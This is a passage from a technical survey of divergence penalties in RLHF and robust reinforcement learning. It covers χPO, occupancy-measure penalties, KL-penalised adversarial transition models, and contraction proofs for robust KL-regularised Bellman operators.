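The KL hedge needs a bound on an exponential moment, but fitting a reward model usually controls something weaker, the mean squared error on responses from μ. The chi-squared divergence matches that quantity. Define the coverage of a policy as C(π) = E_π[π/μ], which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[Δ] = E_μ[ (π/μ) Δ ] ≤ √( C(π) · E_μ[Δ²] ).

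This bound requires only that the error have a finite mean square, as many heavy-tailed errors do. In the one-in-a-billion example, the coverage is about 100,000 and the mean squared error is 0.001, so the bound is 10, which is also the amount by which the score overstates the policy's value. The KL divergence is only 0.15 because it grows with the logarithm of π/μ rather than with the ratio itself, as coverage does.

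*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a training method, χPO. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The KL-regularised optimum satisfies r̂ = α log(π/μ) plus a constant for each prompt, so DPO can fit α log(π/μ) directly to the comparisons. χPO replaces log(π/μ) with π/μ + log(π/μ), which corresponds to penalising both chi-squared and KL divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/α, compared with up to about exp(R/α) under KL alone. With R = 1 and α = 0.05, those factors are 21 and 485 million.

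Their guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With n comparisons, a set Π of candidate policies and a suitable α, the shortfall in true reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

V e^{2R} √( C(π*) log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where V bounds the range of the rewards that the candidate policies imply. The policy therefore competes with every alternative that the data cover well, whereas DPO's data requirement depends on the worst-covered policy in the set. The assumptions are substantial: bounded rewards, preferences that follow a standard logistic model, and a set Π that contains the regularised optimum. The factor e^{2R} also makes the bound loose unless rewards have a small range.

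A small example shows how KL regularisation can fail even when errors are bounded. One safe response has reward 1/2 and probability 1/2 under μ. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. All other responses have reward 0. With n comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the fitted reward model may then swap their rewards. If α is at most 1/(2 log n), DPO then puts a large share of its probability on the bad rare response, while χPO's shortfall against the safe response is only about 1/√n. A somewhat larger α would prevent DPO's failure here, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails for every α.

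They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts and had GPT-4o judge the summaries against a baseline.

| Penalty weight | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. A badly chosen setting harms χPO much less, although the same weight does not constrain the two methods equally, because χPO adds a second penalty to the one DPO uses. These results are stronger evidence that χPO is easier to tune than that it reaches a higher peak quality.

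Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend the idea to Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and the logarithm of coverage at order 2. They prove that, for any order above 1, limiting the divergence also limits the rise in the score, even for many heavy-tailed rewards. This does not by itself show that the responses are good.

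Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails in their experiments by raising a small reward model's proxy scores to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the rating from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from μ. Higher-order penalties kept the proxy and the stronger model in closer agreement. They present this as a stress test because common reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

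### Penalties on the states a policy reaches

When a task has many steps, small changes in action probabilities can add up to very different outcomes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward puts too much weight on cost. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts much like the original, yet it pushes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

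They therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and action. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have correlation c > 0 over the states and actions that the starting policy visits. Measure the gains G_proxy and G_true over the starting policy in standard deviations of each reward. Then

G_true ≥ (1/c) [ G_proxy − √( (1 − c²) χ² ) ],

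where χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. To see why, split the standardised proxy reward into c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times an uncorrelated remainder with variance 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the new policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a comparable bound in general.

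The table gives true rewards from four of the five environments. Each trained result is the median of five runs at the method's best penalty weight. Developers could not choose the weight this way without knowing the true reward.

| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
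| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Most of the improvement comes from penalising occupancy, not from replacing KL with chi-squared. In glucose control, a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, nearly as good as chi-squared, and in the pandemic task a KL penalty on state occupancy alone had the best median, −10.24. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalties on actions and on occupancy coincide, and the small advantage of chi-squared is within the spread between runs. The KL penalty was still very useful there, since training without a penalty left the chatbot far worse than it started. The case for occupancy penalties is stronger for agents that take many steps, although estimating the divergence then requires training another network.

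### KL terms in 2025 and 2026

Much recent training uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes exactly verified rewards as reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy. If so, the KL term has little reward error to guard against and serves a different purpose.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case where the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of a valid answer by e^{1/α} and leaves the relative probabilities among valid answers unchanged. If the original model μ gives valid answers 10% of the time, α = 0.1 raises that to 99.96%. As α approaches zero, the optimum approaches μ conditioned on the answer being valid. Without the penalty, every policy that always gives valid answers is equally good,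 including one that repeats a single answer. A small KL penalty therefore preserves the original model's variety among valid answers while giving up almost no reward.

Developers differ on whether to use the KL penalty. The same paper notes that GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, includes one, and it cites two 2025 papers that argue for dropping the penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the penalty as still common with checkable rewards. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a weight of only 0.001 in its experiments on checkable tasks and no KL term in its main experiments on uncheckable tasks, so developers do not always keep the penalty where rewards are least reliable.

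Other recent methods guard against reward errors by adjusting the reward itself. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces each response's single score with a probability distribution over scores. An adversary can distort this distribution but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. Solving the adversary's problem gives a closed-form adjusted reward, which is then used in the usual KL-penalised objective.

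*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) removes the explicit KL penalty and minimises worst-case regret. Regret is the gap in expected reward between the policy and the best policy under the same altered scores. The adversary can change the scores for a prompt by a total of δ. Suppose two responses score 1 and 0. Maximising the worst-case reward gives them equal probability once δ exceeds 1, which discards the ranking. Minimising worst-case regret still gives the first response a probability of 0.75 at δ = 2, and approaches an even split only as δ grows.

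In the benchmark, the regret method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for the older algorithm PPO and 0.79 for maximising worst-case reward. The last result shows that an explicit adversary can do more harm than the errors it guards against if the alterations it can make don't match those errors well.

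## A KL penalty on the transition model as a softened adversary

The policy penalties covered so far give little protection against a wrong transition model, but a KL penalty on the adversary's choice of model can give some. The adversary may choose any next-state distribution p, but each unit of KL divergence from the best estimate p0 adds θ to the planner's value, which the adversary is trying to minimise. The adversary's problem then has a closed-form solution, so the planner does not have to search for the worst model.

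### The closed form

For any values V of the next states,

min over p of { E_p[V] + θ KL(p‖p0) } = −θ log E_p0 exp(−V/θ),

and the minimiser is p*(s′) ∝ p0(s′) exp(−V(s′)/θ).

*Proof.* Put −V for Q, p0 for μ and θ for α in the soft-maximum formula, then change the sign of both sides. ∎

The adversary tilts p0 exponentially towards low-value states. Suppose two next states have values 0 and 1, p0 = (0.1, 0.9) and θ = 0.5. The tilt multiplies the second probability by e⁻² = 0.135 and then rescales both, which gives p* = (0.451, 0.549). The expected value falls from 0.9 to 0.549. The KL divergence of p* from p0 is 0.408, so the penalty is 0.5 × 0.408 = 0.204, and the expected value plus the penalty is 0.753.

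This total, the soft value, is not a worst-case guarantee, because the planner never really receives the payment. If p* is the true model, the planner gets 0.549. What the formula does guarantee is that, for every p,

E_p[V] ≥ (soft value) − θ KL(p‖p0).

The guarantee covers all models but weakens in proportion to their divergence from p0. The limits of the soft value mirror those of the soft maximum. It approaches the average under p0 as θ grows, and the value of the worst next state that p0 allows as θ approaches zero. The adversary can never use a transition that p0 rules out.

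With many steps, the Bellman operator becomes

(T v)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − γθ log E_p0 exp(−v(s′)/θ) ].

*Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that operators of this kind are γ-contractions and that the fixed point is the best penalised value. The argument for the robust Bellman operator also applies here because the adversary's penalty does not depend on v.

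If the true model diverges from p0 by at most κ at every state and action, a policy's return is at least its penalised value minus γθκ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, θ = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, the deduction is 0.45.

### Risk-sensitive control and multiplier preferences

The expression −θ log E exp(−V/θ) entered decision theory as a description of risk aversion. In 1972 Howard and Matheson studied MDPs in which the planner has an exponential utility function, and the expression is the certain amount such a planner would accept in place of the gamble V. For large θ it is close to

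E[V] − Var(V)/(2θ),

so the planner gives up some average value to reduce variance. With p0 = (0.1, 0.9) and θ = 5, both the approximation and the exact formula give 0.891.

Jacobson showed in 1973 that, for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the exponential criterion gives the same controller as a game against an opponent who disturbs the system at a quadratic cost. Hansen and Sargent brought the idea into economics around 2001. Their decision-maker has a best-estimate model p0 but doubts it, and so ranks plans by the minimum over models p of E_p[u] + θ KL(p‖p0), where u is utility. Economists call these multiplier preferences because θ acts as the Lagrange multiplier for a limit on the divergence.

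A plan has the same value under both readings, but for different reasons. A risk-averse planner trusts p0 and dislikes variation, whereas Hansen and Sargent's planner cares only about the average but distrusts p0. The two motives cannot be told apart from choices among gambles with unknown odds alone, but Strzalecki (2011) showed that they can be if we also observe choices among gambles with known odds.

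This is a drawback for anyone who wants only robustness. A planner who knows for certain that a coin is fair, and who receives 1 for heads and 0 for tails, should value the toss at 0.5, but with θ = 0.5 the soft value is 0.283. The penalty on p makes no distinction between randomness that the planner understands and ignorance about the model.

Over many steps, the equivalence with exponential utility is exact only without discounting. The penalty is then θ times the expected sum of the one-step KL divergences, and this sum equals the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole trajectories. For a deterministic policy, the penalised return is therefore −θ log E exp(−R/θ), where R is the total reward. Discounting breaks this equality because it gives less weight to later divergences, and the recursion above instead adjusts for risk one step at a time.

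Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, define a risk-sensitive criterion that matches the discounted problem exactly. The equivalence also holds for other penalties and includes the ordinary robust MDP as a special case. They prove that exact policy-gradient steps reach a global optimum when the policy is a table of action probabilities. The proof relies on a property that the classical step-by-step measure of risk may lack.

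### A price is not a limit

Most work on robust MDPs gives the adversary a fixed limit κ instead of a price. The two are related by

min over p with KL(p‖p0) ≤ κ of E_p[V] = max over θ ≥ 0 of { −θ log E_p0 exp(−V/θ) − θκ }.

The left side is at least the right side because the guarantee above holds for every θ. Equality holds because the derivative of the soft value with respect to θ is KL(p*‖p0), so at the best θ the adversary's choice p* satisfies KL(p*‖p0) = κ. If κ is large enough for the adversary to reach the worst next state with certainty, the best θ is zero.

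If the KL divergence has a fixed limit, the penalty coefficient has to be solved for at every state and action, whereas if the coefficient is fixed, the divergence is a result of the optimisation. The table shows the result for next-state values of 0 and 1 with θ = 0.5.

| p0 | Average under p0 | Soft value | Average under p* | KL(p*‖p0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.900 | 0.753 | 0.549 | 0.408 |
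| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.283 | 0.119 | 0.328 |

The same penalty coefficient thus corresponds to different radii in the two rows. Setting κ = 0.408 everywhere would reproduce p* in the first row, but in the second it would let the adversary push the average down to 0.083.

The adversary's divergence also depends on how much the next states differ in value. If those in the second row were worth 0 and 2, it would diverge by 0.603 instead of 0.328, whereas a hard limit would allow it the same divergence in both cases. The penalised adversary concentrates on the decisions where it can do most damage. This is often sensible, but θ has to be reset whenever the rewards are rescaled.

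### Can one radius match a penalty everywhere?

A hard limit is slower to compute with than a penalty. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) solves the penalised problem in an experiment with a KL uncertainty set, but claims the guarantee of the constrained one. To justify this, it states a lemma that for any penalty weight there exists a radius such that the penalised update converges linearly to the fixed point of the constrained update. That single radius has to work for every state and action.

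The example contradicts this. Take an MDP with two starting states whose only actions lead to states worth 0 and 1, one with probabilities (0.1, 0.9) and the other with (0.5, 0.5). With θ = 0.5, the penalised update gives next-step values of 0.753 and 0.283. A hard limit gives 0.753 in the first state only if κ = 0.089, and 0.283 in the second only if κ = 0.097. No single κ does both. (These radii are smaller than those in the table because they match the soft value, which includes the adversary's payment, rather than the average under p*.)

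Kitamura and colleagues start from one update but implement another, which uses the tilted model and leaves out the KL penalty. On the example, the implemented update gives 0.549 and 0.119, which would need radii of 0.408 and 0.328, so the lemma fails for it as well.

Leaving out the KL term also undermines convergence. With p0 = (0.5, 0.5), raising the better state's value from 1 to 1.1 lowers the result from 0.119 to 0.110, because the adversary shifts more probability to the worse state. The update is therefore not monotone. Changing the two values from 0 and 1 to 0.05 and 0.95 moves the result by 0.058, or 0.053 after discounting with γ = 0.9. Both exceed the input change of 0.05, so the update is not a contraction. Kitamura and colleagues have since attached an erratum withdrawing their main convergence guarantee, but the error behind the withdrawal is elsewhere in the paper.

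The lemma is adapted from a weaker theorem by Yang and colleagues. Under that theorem, for any given problem, starting distribution and κ, there is a θ at which the best penalised value from that starting distribution equals the best constrained value. There is likewise a κ for any given θ. The two values only have to match on average over the starting distribution, so they can differ in individual states. If the MDP above starts in each of its two states half the time, some κ between 0.089 and 0.097 gives the right average but the wrong value in both states.

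Even this theorem needs a restriction for KL. With p0 = (0.5, 0.5) and κ above log 2 ≈ 0.693, the constrained adversary can force the value to 0, but the soft value stays above 0 for every positive θ.

An exact match is possible if each state-action pair has its own radius. The soft value always lies between the worst reachable value and the average under p0, so some radius reproduces it. But these radii depend on the value function, which is known only after the problem is solved. Like the reward sets that change with the policy, they can't be used to specify in advance which models to guard against.

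### Learning from samples

The planner often has to estimate p0 from data. The KL limit makes this harder because a rare transition can matter a great deal, and a planner who has never observed it will leave it out of the uncertainty set. Bounds on the number of samples needed therefore involve p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in p0.

Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, give the tightest bounds so far for the constrained problem. They assume a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action. For κ below 1, the number of samples sufficient for a policy within ε of the best robust value is, up to constants and logarithms,

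|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²) × [ 1 + min{ e^(κ/p_min), √κ/p_min } + √κ/(1 − γ) ].

The factor outside the brackets is the amount of data ordinary planning needs. When κ is below both p_min and (1 − γ)², the bracket is a constant, so a little robustness requires almost no extra data. With γ = 0.9, p_min = 0.01 and κ = 0.1, the bracket is about 36, whereas the corresponding factor in the best earlier bound, 1/(p_min(1 − γ)), is 1,000.

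Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds for κ above 1 − γ, which together with an earlier result cover every radius. Once κ reaches log(1/p_min), the adversary can make any possible transition certain. Planning then depends only on which transitions are possible, and the number of samples needed falls to about |S||A|/p_min, regardless of ε.

Results for the penalised problem are less complete. Yang and colleagues analyse a chi-squared penalty, not a KL one. With n samples for every state and action, their error bound is of order

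max{ 1/(θ(1 − γ)²), θ } / ( (1 − γ)√n ).

They conclude that θ plays much the same role as 1/κ in the constrained problem. The bounds support this only loosely. The error bound grows without limit as θ increases, even though the problem then approaches ordinary planning. For small θ, the number of samples needed under this bound grows like 1/θ², while their lower bound shrinks like θ², so the true requirement could lie anywhere in a wide range.

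Rare transitions remain difficult to handle when a penalty replaces the limit on KL divergence. Suppose a disaster with value 0 has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, and the alternative has value 10. With θ = 0.5, the tilted model gives the disaster a probability of 0.998, and the soft value is 6.9. A planner whose sample contains no disasters would calculate a soft value of 10.

The penalty has a clearer advantage in the learning algorithm itself. The logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average, so a planner cannot simply insert samples into the closed form. Yang and colleagues use an equivalent formula with an extra variable η, which for KL is

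max over η of { η − θ E_p0 exp( (η − V)/θ − 1 ) }.

The expectation is no longer inside a logarithm, so each observed next state gives an unbiased gradient for η. With a hard limit on the KL divergence, the algorithm would also have to learn the penalty weight, and the gradients can grow without bound. The penalised version allows a form of Q-learning (which updates action values directly from observed transitions) that stores on the order of |S||A| numbers, instead of the |S|²|A| needed for a transition model.

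### Penalising beliefs instead of transitions

The fair coin showed that a penalty on p treats known randomness as if it were ignorance. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by giving the planner a belief b(m | s, a) over possible models m. The adversary pays to distort the belief and cannot alter the randomness within each model. They also charge the policy for departing from a reference policy μ. In the notation used here, their recursion is

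G(s, a) = −θ log E_{m∼b} exp( −E_{p_m}[ r + γF(s′) ] / θ ),

F(s) = α log E_{a∼μ} exp( G(s, a)/α ).

The adversary's soft minimum sits inside the planner's soft maximum. The two weights give familiar methods as limits:

| Policy weight α | Adversary's weight θ | Belief | Resulting planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches 0 | Any | Certain of one model | Ordinary |
| Approaches 0 | Approaches infinity | Spread over models | Bayesian: averages over the belief |
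| Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | Spread over models | Robust: worst model the belief allows |

A positive α makes the policy more random in each case. When θ is negative, the adversary instead biases the belief towards favourable models, which encourages exploration.

In the one-step example with two models, the planner's choice can depend on whether the adversary tilts the averaged transition probabilities or the belief over models. Action A returns 1.0 or 0.2, depending on the model, and action B returns 0.3 or 0.8. With equal belief in the models, A has the higher average. If the adversary tilts the averaged transition probabilities, A has the higher soft value at every θ, because each action leads to a reward of 1 or 0 and A has the higher chance of 1. If the adversary tilts the belief instead, the soft values at θ = 0.5 are 0.455 for A and 0.490 for B. The planner switches to B once θ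 falls below about 0.94, because A's payoff depends more on which model is true. It still doesn't find the mix of A and B that guarantees an expected reward of 0.569, because the adversary distorts the belief separately for each action.

Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that applying the recursion repeatedly converges to a unique solution. As with the earlier operators, each round shrinks the error by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, 66 rounds bring the error below 0.01.

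A grid world experiment illustrates the method, with a goal worth +1, holes worth −1 and "chance tiles" that push the planner in an unknown direction. A nearly deterministic, pessimistic planner (α = 1/11, θ = 1/400) took a narrow corridor that avoided the chance tiles. Its optimistic counterpart took a different narrow corridor with two chance tiles in it. With a more random policy (α = 1/3), both planners preferred wide corridors, where a random step was less likely to end in a hole.

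In a second experiment, the planner updated its belief over 300 steps. A random policy explored more but kept making random mistakes after it had learned the map. Optimism about the model also increased exploration, and its effect should disappear as data accumulate, although strong optimism sometimes kept the planner on a bad route early on. These demonstrations used small hand-built maps and didn't test how the method compares with other robust planners. The integrals over beliefs also require a lot of computation in larger problems.

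### Twice-regularised MDPs

Robustness to transitions does not require KL. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, extend their penalty for a ball of altered rewards to transitions. In each state, the adversary may change the rewards within a ball of radius ρ_r, as before, and may also add any table of changes to the transition probabilities whose Euclidean length is at most ρ_p. The worst case for a policy π is then

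(T_π v)(s) − ‖π(· | s)‖ ( ρ_r + γρ_p ‖v‖ ),

where T_π uses the best-estimate model and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The term for transitions comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A change D to the transition table alters the one-step value by γ Σ_a Σ_s′ π(a | s) D(s′, a) v(s′), which can fall no lower than −γρ_p ‖π(· | s)‖ ‖v‖, and the adversary can reach that bound. The value function has to appear in the penalty because the harm done by a wrong transition depends on what the next states are worth.

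This dependence on v puts contraction at risk. Changing v by d in every state can change ‖v‖ by d√|S|, so the operator shrinks differences by a factor of 1 − ε only if

ρ_p ≤ (1 − γ − ε) / (γ√|S|).

With 25 states, ρ_p must stay below 0.022 when γ = 0.9 and below 0.002 when γ = 0.99. Using a different norm can weaken or remove the limit's dependence on the number of states.

To keep the operator monotone, Derman and colleagues also require ρ_p to be at most the minimum of uᵀP0(· | s, ·)w over non-negative vectors u and w of length 1. This minimum is the smallest transition probability out of state s, because it occurs when u picks out a single action and w a single next state, though Derman and colleagues say its meaning is unclear. The condition therefore stops the adversary from creating negative probabilities. It also forces ρ_p to zero wherever some next state is impossible, as in most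 mazes.

The set also gives the adversary too much freedom because the altered probabilities need not sum to 1. If all 25 states are worth 10, the expected value of the next state is 10 whatever the true transition probabilities are, but with γ = 0.9 and ρ_p = 0.01 the formula still deducts 0.45 at every step for a deterministic policy. Derman and colleagues note that later work restricts the set to probability distributions, which is less conservative but takes more computation.

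The closed form saves computing time. Derman and colleagues timed three methods on a 5 × 5 grid with a rectangular uncertainty set.

| Task | Ordinary | Twice-regularised | Robust, with a numerical solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate one policy | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Find the best policy | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |

Twice-regularised evaluation was about 2,700 times faster than robust evaluation and gave the same values. Much of the speed-up comes from the choice of baseline, which ran a numerical optimiser at every update even though the problem has an explicit solution. Specialised algorithms for other uncertainty sets are also much faster than a generic solver.

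## The robust KL-regularised Bellman operator and why it contracts

Robust Regularized Policy Iteration (RRPI), a method from Lin and colleagues, puts the KL penalty on the planner's policy instead, which lets the fixed limit on the adversary stay in place. They designed RRPI for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try out its policy, so errors in its transition model go uncorrected.

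### The surrogate

RRPI maximises

Ĵ(π; μ) = min over p in P of E_{π,p} Σ_t γ^t [ r(s_t, a_t) − α log( π(a_t | s_t)/μ(a_t | s_t) ) ].

On average, the charge in each state is α KL(π‖μ).

The KL-regularised problem is still a max-min problem, although Lin and colleagues present it as a tractable replacement for an intractable one. The KL term gives a closed form only for the maximisation over policies. The adversary's minimisation is as hard as before, but a rectangular P makes it manageable. With only a few actions, the planner could take an ordinary maximum over them just as easily. The closed form helps more when actions are continuous or the policy is a neural network, because it gives the exact probabilities that the policy should imitate.

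KL divergence is never negative, so Ĵ(π; μ) ≤ J(π). The surrogate's penalised value is therefore a valid, though pessimistic, worst-case guarantee, unlike the soft value from a penalty on the transition model.

### The operator

Write V_Q(s) for the soft maximum of Q in state s:

V_Q(s) = α log E_{a∼μ} exp( Q(s, a)/α ).

The robust KL-regularised Bellman operator is then

(T Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) V_Q(s′).

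The planner's best response is inside V_Q, and the adversary picks the next-state distribution that makes the average of V_Q lowest.

### Why it contracts

Suppose two guesses Q₁ and Q₂ differ by at most d at every state and action. We claim that T Q₁ and T Q₂ differ by at most γd.

*Proof.* We first bound the difference between the soft maxima. Since Q₁ ≤ Q₂ + d, we have exp(Q₁/α) ≤ e^{d/α} exp(Q₂/α) for every action. Averaging under μ preserves this inequality. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by α turns the factor e^{d/α} into an added d, so V_{Q₁} ≤ V_{Q₂} + d in every state. Swapping Q₁ and Q₂ gives V_{Q₂} ≤ V_{Q₁} + d.

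Let p₂ be the adversary's best choice against Q₂, meaning the distribution that minimises the average of V_{Q₂}. Under p₂, the average of V_{Q₁} exceeds the average of V_{Q₂} by at most d. The adversary's best choice against Q₁ makes the average of V_{Q₁} no higher than it is under p₂, so the minimum for Q₁ is at most d above the minimum for Q₂. The same argument holds with Q₁ and Q₂ swapped, so the two minima differ by at most d.

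The reward is the same in T Q₁ and T Q₂ and cancels. Discounting multiplies the remaining difference by γ. ∎

In the one-step example with a rectangular set, uniform μ and α = 0.1, raising B's worst-case value from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the soft maximum from 0.262 to 0.343, an increase of 0.081. The soft maximum responds to each action's value in proportion to the probability of playing that action. Because these probabilities sum to 1, the soft maximum can't change by more than the largest change in any action's value.

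The last step of the proof requires γ below 1. With γ = 1 and a single action that earns a reward of 1 and returns to the same state, every application of T adds 1 to the value, so the iteration never converges. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) covers the undiscounted problem with one known model. In that setting the operator is only a non-expansion (it never increases the distance between two value functions), so convergence needs a separate proof.

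If rewards are bounded, as they are in every finite MDP, T maps bounded functions to bounded functions, which the fixed-point theorem requires. The KL penalty cannot make the values unbounded, even if μ gives some actions tiny probabilities, because the soft maximum always lies between Q's average under μ and Q's largest value.

The proof as written also assumes that the adversary has a best choice, which is true if each P(s, a) is finite or compact, as Lin and colleagues assume. The operator contracts even without this assumption. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, instead use a model that comes within ε of the infimum and then let ε shrink to zero.

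The contraction factor is γ for any α and any size of P. The KL penalty here depends only on the policy, so it does not affect this factor. In twice-regularised MDPs, the penalty grows with the value function, so they contract only if the uncertainty radius is small enough.

The adversary's step in the proof uses only two facts about a minimum: raising the inputs never lowers it, and adding a constant to every input adds the same constant to the result. Milder adversaries can have both properties. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, draw N candidate models at random from a belief at each step and use the k-th worst. Their operator is also a contraction. With k = 1, it averages over the belief when N = 1 and becomes more pessimistic as N grows. They then improve the policy by solving a series of KL-regularised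 sub-problems, much as RRPI does.

### Why the fixed point gives the best policy

Let Q* be the fixed point of T. The second half of RRPI's Theorem 1 is that the policy

π*(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) exp( Q*(s, a)/α )

maximises the surrogate. To prove it, compare π* with an arbitrary policy π, using the operator that evaluates π:

(T_π Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) [ E_π Q(s′, ·) − α KL(π‖μ)(s′) ].

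We assume for now that π plays only actions that μ also plays, so that its KL penalty is finite. T_π is then monotone and a γ-contraction by the argument above. We call its fixed point Q_π.

*Proof.* The expression in square brackets is at most V_Q(s′), with equality when π is proportional to μ exp(Q/α). Hence T_π Q ≤ T Q for every Q, and T_π* Q* = T Q* = Q*. Since T_π* has only one fixed point, Q* is the evaluation of π*.

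For any other policy π, Q_π = T_π Q_π ≤ T Q_π. Because T is monotone, applying it repeatedly to Q_π gives a nondecreasing sequence that converges to Q*. Therefore Q_π ≤ Q*.

It remains to show that Q_π is the worst-case penalised return of π. Q_π is no higher than the return under any single model in P, because T_π takes the minimum at every step. The adversary can also achieve this return. Rectangularity guarantees that its best choices at each state and action together form a model in P, and under that model Q_π satisfies the ordinary evaluation equation for π.

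Finally, the soft-maximum identity gave the exact amount by which any policy falls short of the soft maximum. From state s, the worst-case penalised return of π is therefore

E_π Q_π − α KL(π‖μ) ≤ E_π Q* − α KL(π‖μ) = V_{Q*}(s) − α KL(π‖π*).

This is highest at π = π*, so π* is the best policy from every starting state, and the only one. ∎

(A policy with an infinite charge in some state has a penalised return of minus infinity from there, so it cannot be the best from every state.)

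If the adversary has no best choice, the combined model can still come arbitrarily close to the minimum, so π* remains optimal but no single worst model exists. Rectangularity matters more because the final comparison of returns depends on it. Lin and colleagues describe it as a common assumption but leave it out of the theorem. If the set links the adversary's choices, the operator still contracts, as the unpenalised robust operator does, but the guarantee may not hold.

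### State-rectangular sets

When one choice of model governs all the actions in a state, the operator has to change. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove the corresponding result for an entropy bonus. It covers the KL penalty as well, because the penalty equals an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of α log μ(a | s). If each P(s) is convex and compact, the adversary's minimum moves outside the soft maximum:

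V(s) = min over p in P(s) of α log E_{a∼μ} exp( [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]/α ).

If the uncertainty set is convex, the planner and the adversary can swap the order of their moves without changing the value. When the planner moves second, its best response is again the soft maximum, and the adversary solves a convex problem. If the set is fully rectangular, the swap works even without convexity.

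In the one-step example, suppose the adversary may pick any blend of the two models, with uniform μ and α = 0.1. Its best blend puts a weight of 0.575 on model 2. The planner then plays B with probability 0.615, the same hedge it would choose with no penalty, which secures 0.569. The penalty does not change the policy because the worst-case payoff peaks sharply at this hedge. Moving towards the uniform policy would lower the payoff by 0.6 per unit of probability, and the KL term outweighs that loss only if α exceeds about 1.28. Under the fully rectangular operator, the planner would play B with probability 0.731, which secures only 0.488 when the same model applies to both actions.

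### Earlier versions

Mankowitz and colleagues defined a robust KL-regularised operator in 2019. Theirs acts on state values:

(T V)(s) = sup over π of E_π[ r(s, a) − α log( π(a | s)/μ(a | s) ) + γ inf over p in P(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) ].

This operator applies the adversary's move first and then the planner's best response, while RRPI's operator applies them in the opposite order. Their fixed points therefore contain the same information, since the soft maximum of Q* is V*. Mankowitz and colleagues prove contraction both for a given policy and for the supremum over policies, and they bound the error of the policy after a finite number of rounds.

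Mankowitz and colleagues do not write the supremum in closed form within the operator and, according to Mai and Jaillet, do not explicitly show that the resulting policy is optimal over an infinite horizon. They hold μ fixed in their proofs, but their algorithm sets it to the previous policy.

Mai and Jaillet supplied the missing results two years later: the soft-maximum form, the optimality of the policy, and the equality of max-min and min-max. They also gave the version with a KL penalty towards a fixed policy, as a way to update an existing plan without replacing it entirely. Nearly everything in RRPI's Theorem 1 was therefore known by 2021, although Lin and colleagues cite neither paper. RRPI's addition is a theorem about moving the reference policy.

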